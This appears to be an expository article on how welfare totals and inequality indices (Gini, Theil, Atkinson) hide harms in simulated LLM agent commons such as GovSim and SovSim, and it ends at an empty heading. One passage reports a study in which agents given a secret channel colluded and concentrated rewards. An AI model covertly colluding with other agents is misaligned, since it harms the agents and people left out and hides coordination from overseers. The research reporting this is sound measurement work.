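# What aggregate welfare hides in simulated AI agent populations

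## Agent sandboxes and the welfare total

In research on populations of AI agents, aggregate welfare is the total payoff that a group of agents collects in a simulation, or the average per agent. Researchers use it to compare language models or sets of rules. They have several agents fish in the same lake, trade in the same market or share the same work, then add up what the agents earned and treat a higher figure as a better outcome. The word "welfare" comes from economics and here means only recorded payoff, whether or not the agents have experiences.

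A single welfare figure for a whole group is convenient and, for some questions, the right measure, but it doesn't show how the agents divided the payoffs. The figure can stay the same or rise while one agent loses nearly everything, and it doesn't reflect losses to people whose payoffs the simulation doesn't track. Researchers can also use an index of inequality, the payoff of the worst-off agent, a comparison with what an agent would have had by staying out, or separate averages for separate groups. Each of these measures detects only some of these harms.

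### How a sandbox records payoffs

An agent sandbox is a simulated environment in which several language-model agents act, communicate and receive recorded payoffs. Ordinary software tracks the state of the world, such as the number of fish in a lake. It sends each agent a written description of the situation, extracts a move from the agent's reply, updates the state and records the agent's payoff. One complete play is called a run, and researchers usually repeat it with different random seeds because the agents' choices vary.

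An agent's payoff is the amount of reward, money or resource it collects in one run. A run with *n* agents produces a payoff vector (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). Aggregate welfare is either the sum of the payoffs, *W* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, or their mean, *W*/*n*. If the number of agents is fixed, the sum and the mean rank runs in the same order, so "the total" can refer to either.

Many later studies build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to find out whether language models can share a commons, a resource that everyone can draw on and that shrinks with each unit taken. In the fishery version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. The instructions set the price of fish at $1,000 a ton and tell each agent to optimise its income over many months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic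 to grass for sheep and clean river water for factories.

At the start of each month, the agents choose privately and simultaneously how much fish to take. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none remain. The agents then learn what everyone caught and discuss it in a group chat, where they can bargain, complain or propose a limit. At the end of the month the remaining fish double in number, up to the cap of 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the resource collapses and nobody can catch anything more. Otherwise the run lasts twelve months.

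Because the stock doubles each month, the group can take half of it every month without shrinking it. From a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Taking slightly more depletes the stock quickly. If all five agents take 12 tons each, the first harvest leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow back to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons but get only the remaining 40, leaving no fish to reproduce. The agents average 32 tons each, whereas they would have caught 120 each over a year by taking 10 a month.

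### The metrics and where they came from

Later studies commonly take five measures from GovSim. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, for instance, use exactly these:

| Metric | What it measures | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months for which the stock stays above 5, at most 12 | The state of the resource |
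| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | The state of the resource, over many runs |
| Gain | Harvest per agent over the whole run, averaged across the agents | Payoffs |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient, an index of the gaps between agents' payoffs | Payoffs |
| Over-usage | Share of harvest decisions that exceed the sustainable threshold | Decisions of all agents, pooled |

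Only gain measures aggregate welfare. Piatti and colleagues define it for each agent, but their result tables report the mean, which cannot exceed 120. They also report a sixth measure, efficiency, which restates the gain as the group's total harvest as a percentage of the best possible 600 tons. The two survival measures describe the lake and contain no payoffs. Equality is calculated from the agents' payoffs, but it measures their spread, not their level. Over-usage pools agents' decisions instead of their earnings, and it also hides differences between agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of groups in which one agent has more power than the rest, points out that total over-usage does not show which agents broke the limit, and reports the figure separately for the dominant agent and its subordinates.

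Reporting several measures side by side predates language-model agents. Piatti and colleagues took the practice from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), whose paper *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* studied agents that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. These agents moved around a two-dimensional map and collected apples. The chance that a picked apple would grow back was 10% per time step with more than four apples nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, and a hit removed the target from the game for 25 steps.

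Perolat and colleagues summarised each episode with four social-outcome metrics because they judged that no single number can adequately track a system whose members have partly conflicting interests. Efficiency, which they also call the utilitarian metric, is the sum of all agents' rewards divided by the length of the episode. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it drops when everybody eats early and starves later. Peace is the average number of agents who are not in a time-out.

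Their own training runs show this. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents moved about at random, apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was close to its peak. Then the agents learned to harvest well and stripped the map, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. It began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above where it had started. During the recovery the peace metric fell steadily, because the agents had learned to shoot each other out of the game. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back. Someone who followed only the total would have seen the collapse and the recovery, but not how the recovery came about.

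Researchers still repeat the warning. Piatti and colleagues give it as their reason for using several metrics, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds that scalar measures can mask problems such as high inequality. But the headline result is often a total. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of prompting agents to divide up work without talking to each other, and its abstract summarizes the GovSim experiment as a rise in total gain from 207 to 400. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim, uses "social welfare" to mean the group's total harvest, and reports that elected leaders raised it by 55.4%. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), the main measure of collective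 welfare is the agents' total utility divided by the highest total they could have reached.

### Why researchers add payoffs up

Total welfare is a useful measure partly because it is sensitive to resource collapse, the failure that commons experiments exist to study. Five GovSim agents who empty the lake in the first month collect 100 tons between them, while a group that fishes at the sustainable limit all year collects 600. Totals also reflect waste, which survival measures cannot. In the fishery runs of Piatti and colleagues, groups of GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o agents (both long since superseded) kept the lake alive for the full twelve months every time. The GPT-4-turbo groups averaged 108.8 tons per agent, but the GPT-4o groups averaged only 71.4 because they left so many fish in the water.

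The welfare total is also simple. Often neither of two runs is obviously better, because some agents do better in one and some in the other, and a researcher has to decide how to weigh them. Adding up the payoffs ranks the runs by giving every unit of payoff the same weight, whoever receives it. This produces one number per run, which is easy to average, test for significance and report in an abstract.

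The right total still depends on the game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of agents that break public promises, uses a separate measure of collective welfare for each of its games. It uses total contributions for a public-goods game and the negative of the total bill for a shared dinner. For a game where the smallest effort determines everyone's reward, it uses that smallest effort. Adding up efforts in that game would count work that benefits nobody.

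A third argument rests on symmetry. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), all five agents in GovSim's standard set-up are instances of the same model. They also receive the same instructions. If the agents differ only in name, each has the same expected payoff before the run starts, and that expected payoff is the mean. The argument is stronger in some two-player games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that when two identical agents face the same payoff table, their payoffs in a round can differ only if one cooperates while the other defects. For example, if mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing, the possible totals are 6, 2 and 5. A total of 5 then shows that one agent exploited the other, but not which.

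With more players and more possible moves, identical agents can end a run with very different payoffs. In the river version of GovSim, Piatti and colleagues report that groups of Llama-3-8B agents and groups of Llama-3-70B agents all used up the clean water in the first month. Both therefore show a gain of exactly 20.0, which is 100 units divided by five agents, regardless of who took what. On a scale where 100 means equal payoffs, the 8B groups scored 42.9 for equality and the 70B groups scored 91.6. One split that would produce the lower score gives a single agent about 77 units and the other four just under 6 each. Because the agents are identical before the run, the mean is a fair forecast for any one of them, but it is a poor description of what that agent actually received. This argument does not apply where roles differ, as between buyers and sellers, or where researchers place the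 agents under test among others whose behaviour they fixed in advance.

The last argument is that a larger total leaves more to share. If agents can pay each other, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off, so a researcher may want to maximise the sum first and treat its division as a separate problem. Economists have long used this reasoning to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. It works only if the transfer is possible and, for anyone who cares about the losers, only if it actually happens. GovSim's agents can harvest and talk, but the rules don't let them hand over fish or money, so a high group total doesn't help an agent that ends the year with little.

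### Ten agents, three outcomes

A small example isolates what gets lost in the addition. Ten agents play a game that can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten agents get 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | Nine agents get 11, one gets 1 | 100 | 10 |
| C | Five agents get 12, five get 8 | 100 | 10 |

The three outcomes have the same aggregate welfare. A researcher who saw only the last two columns could not tell an even split from one in which a single agent received a tenth of the average, or from one in which half the group received a third less than the other half. These are different situations unless the agents can transfer payoffs, in which case they could turn B into A by having each of the nine richer agents give 1 to the poorest, and C into A by having each of the richer five give 2 to a different one of the poorer five.

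The sum also doesn't show which agent received which payoff. In outcome B, any of the ten agents could be the loser, and it matters whether the same agent loses in every run or the loser varies. Outcome C is a case of mild inequality if the five agents on 8 are scattered at random, but if they are all the sellers in a market and the five on 12 are the buyers, the market puts sellers at a disadvantage. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the payoff vector and a record of which agent, in which role, earned each entry.

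A large individual loss has little effect on the mean because it is averaged over the whole population. If one agent's payoff falls by *d* and nothing else changes, the total falls by *d* and the mean by *d*/*n*. For example, when one agent's payoff in outcome A falls from 10 to 1, that agent loses 90% of its payoff, but the group's mean falls only 9%, from 10 to 9.1. The same loss would lower the mean to 9.91 in a population of 100 and to 9.991 in a population of 1,000, so it is harder to detect in the average of a larger simulation.

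Even that trace disappears if the other agents together gain *d*, an average of only *d*/(*n* − 1) each, because the total then stays the same. With ten agents, nine gains of 1 cancel a loss of 9, which gives outcome B. With 100 agents, gains of about 0.09 each cancel the same loss. If the others together gain more than *d*, the total rises and the run looks like an improvement.

Random variation between runs can also hide one agent's loss. For the GPT-4o fishery runs, Piatti and colleagues report a mean gain of 71.4 tons with a spread of 7.7. If one of the five agents had lost half its catch, around 36 tons, the group's mean would have dropped by about 7 tons, which is less than the spread between runs. Faulkner and colleagues ran some of their elections with twenty agents, and in a group that size the same loss would lower the mean by only a quarter as much.

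Those twenty-agent runs also contain something close to outcome B, but with a rising total. Without leaders, the GPT-4.1 agents exhausted the resource in the first cycle and took 100 units in all, an average of 5 each. With an election among four candidates of different temperaments, the resource lasted 5.8 cycles on average and the total rose by about 60%, to about 160 units. The candidate with an altruistic persona, however, harvested only 0.31 units per cycle, or roughly 1.8 over a run, well under half the average agent's harvest in the runs without leaders. The competitive candidate took 6.55 units per cycle, or about 38 over a run. Faulkner and colleagues had instructed the altruist to favour the group even at its own expense, so nobody forced the loss on it, but the same harvests would give the same total if somebody had.

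Three kinds of harm can disappear from a total in this way. The first is harm to an exploited agent, as in outcome B, whose loss is averaged over the population or offset by what the others gained from it. The second is harm to a group, as in outcome C when the five agents that receive 8 share a role, and their moderate losses are cancelled by gains elsewhere. Neither outcome is proof of harm by itself, since a payoff of 8, or even of 1, may be more than the agent could have got by not taking part. But the payoff vector contains at least some of the evidence needed to investigate these two kinds.

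The third kind is a harmed third party, someone whom the agents' actions affect but whose payoff is not in the score. Even outcome A, the equal one, can hide this harm. GovSim's river scenario counts the earnings of the five factory owners who pollute the water. If a town downstream drank from the same river, its losses would not appear in the payoff vector, so they would not change the total or any other measure computed from that vector.

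## The Gini coefficient: what it adds and what it misses

Researchers who want to know how a group divided its payoffs usually report the Gini coefficient next to the welfare total. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced this index of inequality in 1912, and economists use it mostly for incomes and wealth within a country. For a run with *n* agents, it is the average gap between two agents' payoffs, divided by twice the mean payoff:

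*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* × Σᵢ *x*ᵢ)

The double sum goes through every agent *i* and every agent *j*, so it counts each gap twice. A value of 0 means all payoffs are equal. GovSim's equality score is 1 − *G*, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* computes it from each agent's total payoff over a run.

The three ten-agent outcomes are small enough to work out by hand. The denominator is 2 × 10 × 100 = 2,000 each time.

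| Outcome | Pairs with a gap | Sum of gaps, each counted twice | *G* | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all get 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: nine get 11, one gets 1 | 9 pairs, gap 10 | 180 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| C: five get 12, five get 8 | 25 pairs, gap 4 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The coefficient separates A from the other two. But it ranks B as slightly more equal than C, although one agent in B receives a tenth of an equal share and every agent in C receives at least four fifths of one. This happens because *G* averages the gaps between pairs of agents. The loser in B belongs to only 9 of the 45 pairs, and the other 36 pairs have no gap. In a larger group the loser belongs to a smaller fraction of the pairs, so a single exploited agent has less effect on *G*, much as it has less effect on the mean. If one agent out of 100 gets a tenth of the mean and the other 99 share the rest equally,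 *G* is only 0.009.

### Why B and C are hard to rank

The Lorenz curve, devised by the economist Max Lorenz in 1905, shows where the two outcomes differ. It plots the share of the total held by the poorest agent, the poorest two, the poorest three and so on. If all payoffs are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal, and *G* is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve. In B the poorest agent holds 1% of the total, the poorest three hold 23% and the poorest five hold 45%. In C the figures are 8%, 24% and 40%. The curve for B starts below the curve for C and crosses it between the third and fourth agents.

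That crossing matters because of a result in Atkinson (1970). Evaluators who all prefer equality may disagree about how strongly they prefer it. When they compare distributions with the same mean, they are certain to agree on a ranking only if the Lorenz curves do not cross. When the curves cross, different indices can give different rankings because they weight parts of the distribution differently. The Gini coefficient rates B as more equal than C because of its particular weights, and a researcher who uses it accepts those weights, even if unintentionally.

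*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the standard requirement for an inequality measure, the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one makes the distribution more equal if it does not reverse their order. *G* satisfies it. For a transfer of a given size, however, the drop in *G* depends on how many places apart the two agents rank, not on how poor the recipient is. Suppose ten agents have 10, 20, 30 and so on to 100. Moving 5 units from the agent with 30 to the agent with 10 lowers *G* from 0.300 to 0.296, and so does moving 5 units from the agent with 100 to the agent with 80. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects to this property because the index can treat a redistribution among millionaires as equal to one that helps the very poor.

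The index is also fairly insensitive to extremes at the top. *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure* (2021) compares two distributions that both have a Gini coefficient of 0.5: an exponential distribution, in which very large values are rare, and a Pareto distribution with a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite.

Still, the coefficient detects harms that other common statistics miss. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered language-model agents a secret communication channel in two games: Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, and Cleanup, in which agents must clean a shared river so that apples will grow. With the channel available, the equality score fell from 0.741 to 0.595 in Liar's Bar and from 0.937 to 0.670 in Cleanup. Counts of wins, bluffs and challenges did not directly show that some agents were collecting more of the reward.

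### Small groups

The Gini coefficient of a finite group cannot reach 1, although people often describe it as running from 0 to 1. *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family of measurements* (2015) gives the maximum for non-negative payoffs as (*n* − 1)/*n*. Four agents reach this maximum if one takes all 100 units. Three pairs then have a gap of 100, the double sum is 600, and *G* is 600/800 = 0.75. The maximum is 0.5 for two agents, 0.8 for GovSim's five and 0.95 for twenty. An equality score of 0.2 in a five-agent fishery therefore means that one agent caught everything. According to the same paper, *G* is never smaller than the share of members who get nothing, so if four agents out of ten end with zero, the coefficient is at least 0.4.

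Multiplying *G* by *n*/(*n* − 1) makes its maximum 1 for a group of any size. *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) calls the result the normalised Gini coefficient. However, normalisation can give different scores to groups of different sizes that have identical proportions. Two agents with 12 and 8 have an ordinary coefficient of 0.10, the same as the ten agents of outcome C, because C consists of five copies of that pair. After normalisation, the pair scores 0.20 and the group of ten scores 0.11. A researcher who compares groups of different sizes has to choose between a common maximum and equal scores for identical proportions, and should state which version the figures use.

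*A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (2025) uses the same correction for a different reason. It divides by *n*(*n* − 1) to estimate the inequality of a large population from a random sample, and it cites earlier work suggesting that even this estimate is too low for heavy-tailed distributions. Five agents in a sandbox are the whole population, not a sample, so this bias doesn't affect a description of one run, but it does matter when predicting how unequal such runs tend to be.

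Small samples also make the coefficient uncertain. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) predicted that the Gini coefficient of agents' scores in a running competition would exceed 0.7. In one snapshot it was 0.582, but the 95% interval from ten thousand bootstrap resamples (random redraws of the data) ran from 0.41 to 0.72. With a baseline of only 22 seats, the data could not firmly rule out the prediction.

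### Rich or poor, buyer or seller

If every payoff in a run doubles, *G* stays the same because its numerator and denominator both double. This lets researchers compare runs that use different currencies, but it also means that *G* does not measure how much anyone received. In GovSim, five agents that take 20 tons each in the first month and destroy the fishery have an equality score of 1, the same as five agents that fish sustainably for a year and collect 120 tons each.

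Like the total, the Gini coefficient stays the same if agents swap payoffs, so outcome C has a coefficient of 0.10 whether or not the five agents who receive 8 are all sellers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment on music charts with 13 populations of language-model agents and measured how unevenly the agents' choices were spread across 48 songs. The mean Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares was 0.446 when agents chose independently and 0.794 under strong social influence. The coefficient doesn't show which songs were popular, and two repetitions could be similarly unequal even if agents favoured entirely different songs, so the study needed a separate measure to compare which songs were most popular.

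Researchers don't always compute the Gini coefficient from agents' payoffs. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* applies it to the number of residents in each of nine city blocks, because a high welfare ratio might hide nearly empty blocks. In *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, the coefficient is 0.582 for scores after taxes, refunds and bonuses, and 0.745 for the raw count of nodes per agent in the same snapshot. The paper attributes the difference to redistribution. A summary could report either figure as "the Gini coefficient of the arena".

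### Losses and totals near zero

Agents in markets and betting games can lose money, and then the formula can produce nonsense. *Measuring inequality in society-oriented Lotka–Volterra-type kinetic equations* (2025) points out that the coefficient stays between 0 and 1 only if no value is negative. A variation on outcome B illustrates the problem. Nine agents get 11 each, and the tenth makes a loss:

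| Payoff of the tenth agent | Total | *G* | *G* with absolute payoffs in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −89 | 10 | 9 | 0.48 |
| −99 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| −109 | −10 | −10.8 | 0.52 |

The last row shows the run in which the tenth agent suffers most, yet its equality score is 11.8, far above the 1 that means perfect equality. The right-hand column uses a correction from *Beware the Gini Index!*, which replaces the sum of payoffs in the denominator with the sum of their absolute values. The corrected index equals the ordinary one when no payoff is negative, and it stays between 0 and 1 when some are. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* also used a modified index because its simulated players could have negative wealth.

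Adding a constant to every payoff so that none is negative changes the Gini coefficient. For example, adding 100 to each payoff in outcome B leaves the gaps between payoffs unchanged but multiplies the total by 11, so *G* drops from 0.09 to 0.008. A starting endowment has the same effect if the researcher counts it as part of the payoff.

Even without losses, the coefficient becomes unstable when the total is close to zero, because small gaps are then large relative to the mean. For numerical stability, one check in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* leaves out the few games whose total is below a threshold. Other researchers' code includes a rule for totals of zero, and some of these rules assign a Gini coefficient of 0 to a run in which nobody receives anything. Before comparing equality scores across runs that include collapses, a reader needs to know whether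 the collapsed runs are counted as perfectly equal or left out of the average.

### Levelling down

An equality score can rise when some agents lose and nobody gains. If the nine richer agents in outcome B fall from 11 to 1, all ten have the same payoff. *G* improves from 0.09 to 0, the total drops from 100 to 10, and the agent that already had 1 is no better off.

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, credits Derek Parfit with the name and adds that opponents of egalitarianism had long used the argument. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, argues that people who believe inequality is bad in itself must accept that a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in one respect than a world where some are better off. He expected most people to find that unacceptable.

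Some egalitarians accept the conclusion but deny that it seriously weakens their view. As Jim Delaney recalled in a 2020 online discussion of the lecture, Parfit distinguished a moderate version of egalitarianism. A moderate egalitarian can say that levelling down is better in one way but worse overall, because the lost welfare matters more than the gain in equality.

Larry Temkin goes further and rejects the assumption behind the objection, which is that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. Many people think it is bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, even if nobody would benefit from a change. If they are right, the assumption is false, and equality could also matter even when it benefits nobody. Temkin concludes in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians need not abandon or seriously revise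 their view.

Parfit's own alternative is the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but gaps between people do not matter in themselves. On this view levelling down has nothing in its favour, since it benefits nobody. Temkin (2003) replies in *Equality, priority or what?* that giving priority to the worse-off is no substitute for a concern with equality. The objection also does not apply to those Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only where it is unjust, which depends on how it came about. They would want to know whether the agent with a payoff of 1 in outcome B was cheated or chose to take less, which the payoff vector alone does not show.

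For a sandbox study, the moderate reply is probably the most useful, because it supports reporting equality as one consideration among several but not ranking runs by equality alone. In a neighbouring field, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that designers of predictive systems have caused avoidable harm to everyone involved by enforcing equality between groups as a default.

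Levelling down also happens in simulated commons. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated a network of 50 individuals, none of them language models. Each one contributed to shared pools or held back, and tended to copy neighbours who were doing better. The pools grew by up to 50%, and the software then divided them. An individual whose resources had fallen too low could no longer contribute.

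When the software divided every pool equally, individuals did better by holding back than by contributing, so cooperation collapsed and average resources fell to nearly zero. In three of the four types of network, the Gini coefficient also approached 0, because everyone was equally poor. In the fourth it came close to 1, because a very few individuals still held resources. Dividing the pools in proportion to contributions kept about half the population cooperating, with a coefficient of about 0.65. In a 200-step test on one type of network, a learned allocation rule brought cooperation close to 100%, with a coefficient of about 0.3. Someone who judged only by the Gini coefficient would in most cases have preferred equal division, even though it left the population with almost nothing.

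### The Theil and Atkinson indices

Two other indices from economics address some of these limits. The Theil index, named after the Dutch economist Henri Theil, compares each payoff with the mean payoff *μ*:

*T* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ/*μ*) ln(*x*ᵢ/*μ*)

It is 0 when all payoffs are equal and ln *n* when one agent has everything. Its main attraction is that it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them, which the Gini coefficient in general does not. If group *g* receives a share *s*ᵍ of the total, has mean payoff *μ*ᵍ and has internal Theil index *T*ᵍ, then

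*T* = Σᵍ *s*ᵍ ln(*μ*ᵍ/*μ*) + Σᵍ *s*ᵍ *T*ᵍ

The first sum is the between-group part and the second is the within-group part. Suppose each outcome has five buyers and five sellers. In C, all the sellers get 8 and all the buyers get 12, so there is no inequality within either group and the between-group part, 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020, is the whole index. If the loser in B is a seller, the sellers average 9 and the buyers 11, the between-group part is 0.005, and the other 0.066 comes from the gap among the sellers. If the payoffs in C were scattered so that three sellers and two buyers got 8, the index would still be 0.020, but the between-group part would shrink to 0.001. A researcher needs this split to tell a disadvantaged role from scattered bad luck, but has to choose the groups beforehand and look at the group means to see which side is losing.

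Atkinson's index starts from the evaluator. It asks what payoff, given to every agent, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. Atkinson called this the equally distributed equivalent, and the index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean. The answer depends on a parameter *ε*, the evaluator's aversion to inequality:

*A* = 1 − (1/*μ*) × [(1/*n*) × Σᵢ *x*ᵢ^(1 − *ε*)]^(1/(1 − *ε*))

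When *ε* = 1, the formula becomes one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. The parameter *ε* sets how much more an extra unit counts when it goes to a poorer agent. An extra unit for an agent with 1 unit counts 11 times as much as one for an agent with 11 units when *ε* is 1, and 121 times as much when *ε* is 2. When *ε* is 0, it counts the same for both agents, and the index is always 0.

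| Index | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| Theil | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| Theil, between buyers and sellers | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Theil, within the two groups | 0.066 | 0 |
| Atkinson, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Atkinson, *ε* = 1 | 0.135 | 0.020 |
| Atkinson, *ε* = 2 | 0.450 | 0.040 |

Both indices reverse the Gini ranking, with B clearly less equal than C. With *ε* = 1, the equally distributed equivalent is 8.65 in B and 9.80 in C. An evaluator with that degree of aversion would give up 13.5% of the total in B to have the rest divided equally, but only 2% in C. B ranks as less equal for every positive *ε* because the two Lorenz curves cross only once, the poorest agents do better in C, and C also has the smaller variance (4 against 9). Atkinson examined such comparisons in *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973 and published in 2008.

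The equally distributed equivalent is often more informative than the index because it depends on the level of payoffs as well as their spread. When levelling down turns B into ten payoffs of 1, the Atkinson index improves to 0, as the Gini coefficient does, but the equivalent falls from 8.65 to 1. In line with the Priority View, any agent's gain raises the equivalent, and a gain of the same size raises it more when it goes to a poorer agent. As *ε* grows without limit, the equivalent approaches the lowest payoff.

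Neither index works with negative payoffs. When *ε* is 1 or above, a single payoff of zero raises the Atkinson index to its maximum of 1, regardless of what the other agents receive. An *ε* below 1 is more practical in commons games, where an agent can easily end with nothing.

Somebody also has to choose *ε*. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) regards this as the great value of Atkinson's approach because it makes the evaluator's judgement explicit. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) propose finding such a parameter by asking a person or a language model to compare distributions. Their method is designed to recover averages from a family that includes the equally distributed equivalent, and they report that a few questions are enough. Without such a procedure, researchers can report results for several values of *ε* or use several indices.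 *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021), which trained agents in a simulated market, used the Gini coefficient, the Atkinson index with *ε* = 1 and a third index side by side.

### A benchmark that multiplies equality by efficiency

Another approach combines equality and efficiency in one score. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a score to test how language models distribute work. A retitled version appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics venue.

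The model under test plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks to twelve members, each a smaller language model. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. A member earns a commission for every task it receives, whether or not it succeeds, so the number of tasks serves as its payoff. If a member fails, the mayor can give the task to another. The mayor is instructed to allocate tasks both fairly and efficiently, and receives current figures for both after each assignment. Shi and colleagues built 63 cases of 50 tasks and grouped the tasks so that the same members tend to do well throughout a case. The mayor therefore faces a lasting conflict between using the best workers and spreading the work.

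Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient of the task counts. Efficiency is return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost of producing them. The final score is the product, (1 − *G*) × ROI. Shi and colleagues tested 20 models, all since superseded, and four simple rules:

| Allocator | Fairness | ROI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: pick the member with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
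| Rule: pick among the members with the highest ROI | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: pick from the top six by ROI | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

(The scores are not exactly the products of the two columns, probably because the averaging over cases came after the multiplication.)

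Shi and colleagues conclude that rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard was a poor guide to rank on theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for first on the chatbot leaderboard, came 19th on theirs. They also conclude that most models lean towards efficiency, which leads to severe inequality, and that the allocations are easy to influence. Promising the model a reward for equality, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised fairness by 0.08 on average but lowered ROI by about 7 points with the promise and 6 with the threat. Appeals to norms or values had much weaker effects.

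The simple rules make the second conclusion less convincing. All 20 models distributed the work less equally than random assignment did, but their highest ROI was about 69, compared with 122 for the efficiency rule. GPT-5-High scored about half as high on fairness as random assignment, and its ROI was only 31% higher. A preference for efficiency should have produced a larger gain. Shi and colleagues partly explain this by noting that many of the weaker allocators relied heavily on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when members' results differed. Some of the inequality therefore looks like poor judgement about who was good at the work.

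Random assignment also gives a baseline for the Gini coefficient. The rule favours nobody, but its fairness is 0.817 rather than 1 because, over a hundred or so draws, some members get picked more often than others by luck. Chance alone therefore produces a coefficient of about 0.18 in this set-up.

Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness (one minus the Gini coefficient) by ROI so that an allocator could not score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. The product prevents this only when one factor is zero. Otherwise, an allocator can halve fairness and keep its score by doubling ROI. The efficiency rule beat every model even though its fairness was 0.25, the value that results if three members share all the work equally and nine get none. Fairness cannot reach zero with twelve members, because the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 11/12. An allocator that gave every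 task to one member would still score a twelfth of its ROI.

Fairness also has less room to grow than ROI. Its maximum is 1, so the best model, at 0.594, could raise its score by at most 68% through a more equal division. ROI has no such cap, and it varied by a factor of more than three among the allocators in the table. Hunyuan-TurboS traded ROI for fairness when it was promised a reward for equality. Its fairness rose from about 0.45 to 0.62 and its ROI fell from 69 to 48. Its score hardly changed, from 28.06 to 27.63, even though it now treated the members more equally.

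A product is easier to interpret when both factors come from the same payoffs. The mean payoff multiplied by the equality score is a weighted sum in which poorer agents count for more. In a group of ten, the poorest agent's payoff has a weight of 0.19, the next one's 0.17, and so on down to 0.01 for the richest. Since every weight is positive, levelling down lowers the result. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* includes this function in a wider family of fair welfare functions. The function still puts B, at 9.1, slightly ahead of C, at 9.0. The benchmark's score lacks this interpretation because it multiplies the equality of task counts by the ratio of correct answers to computing cost, and no welfare judgement determines how to trade one off against the other.

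Researchers can report total welfare and the Gini coefficient separately, which avoids having to decide how much total welfare to trade for equality. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which trains agents to harvest apples from a shared orchard, plots the total number of apples eaten next to the Gini coefficient. The plots show that one training method collected more apples than another but divided them less equally.

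## When one agent takes more from a shared resource

All five agents in GovSim's standard set-up follow the same rules, but in many real commons a landowner or an official has more control over the resource than everyone else. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Abhilekh Borah, May 2026) introduces SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), which simulates such cases by giving one of four agents more power than the other three. This usually lowers the group's total payoff, often drastically. With some models, however, the total rises slightly while three of the four agents end up with less.

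### The rules of SovSim

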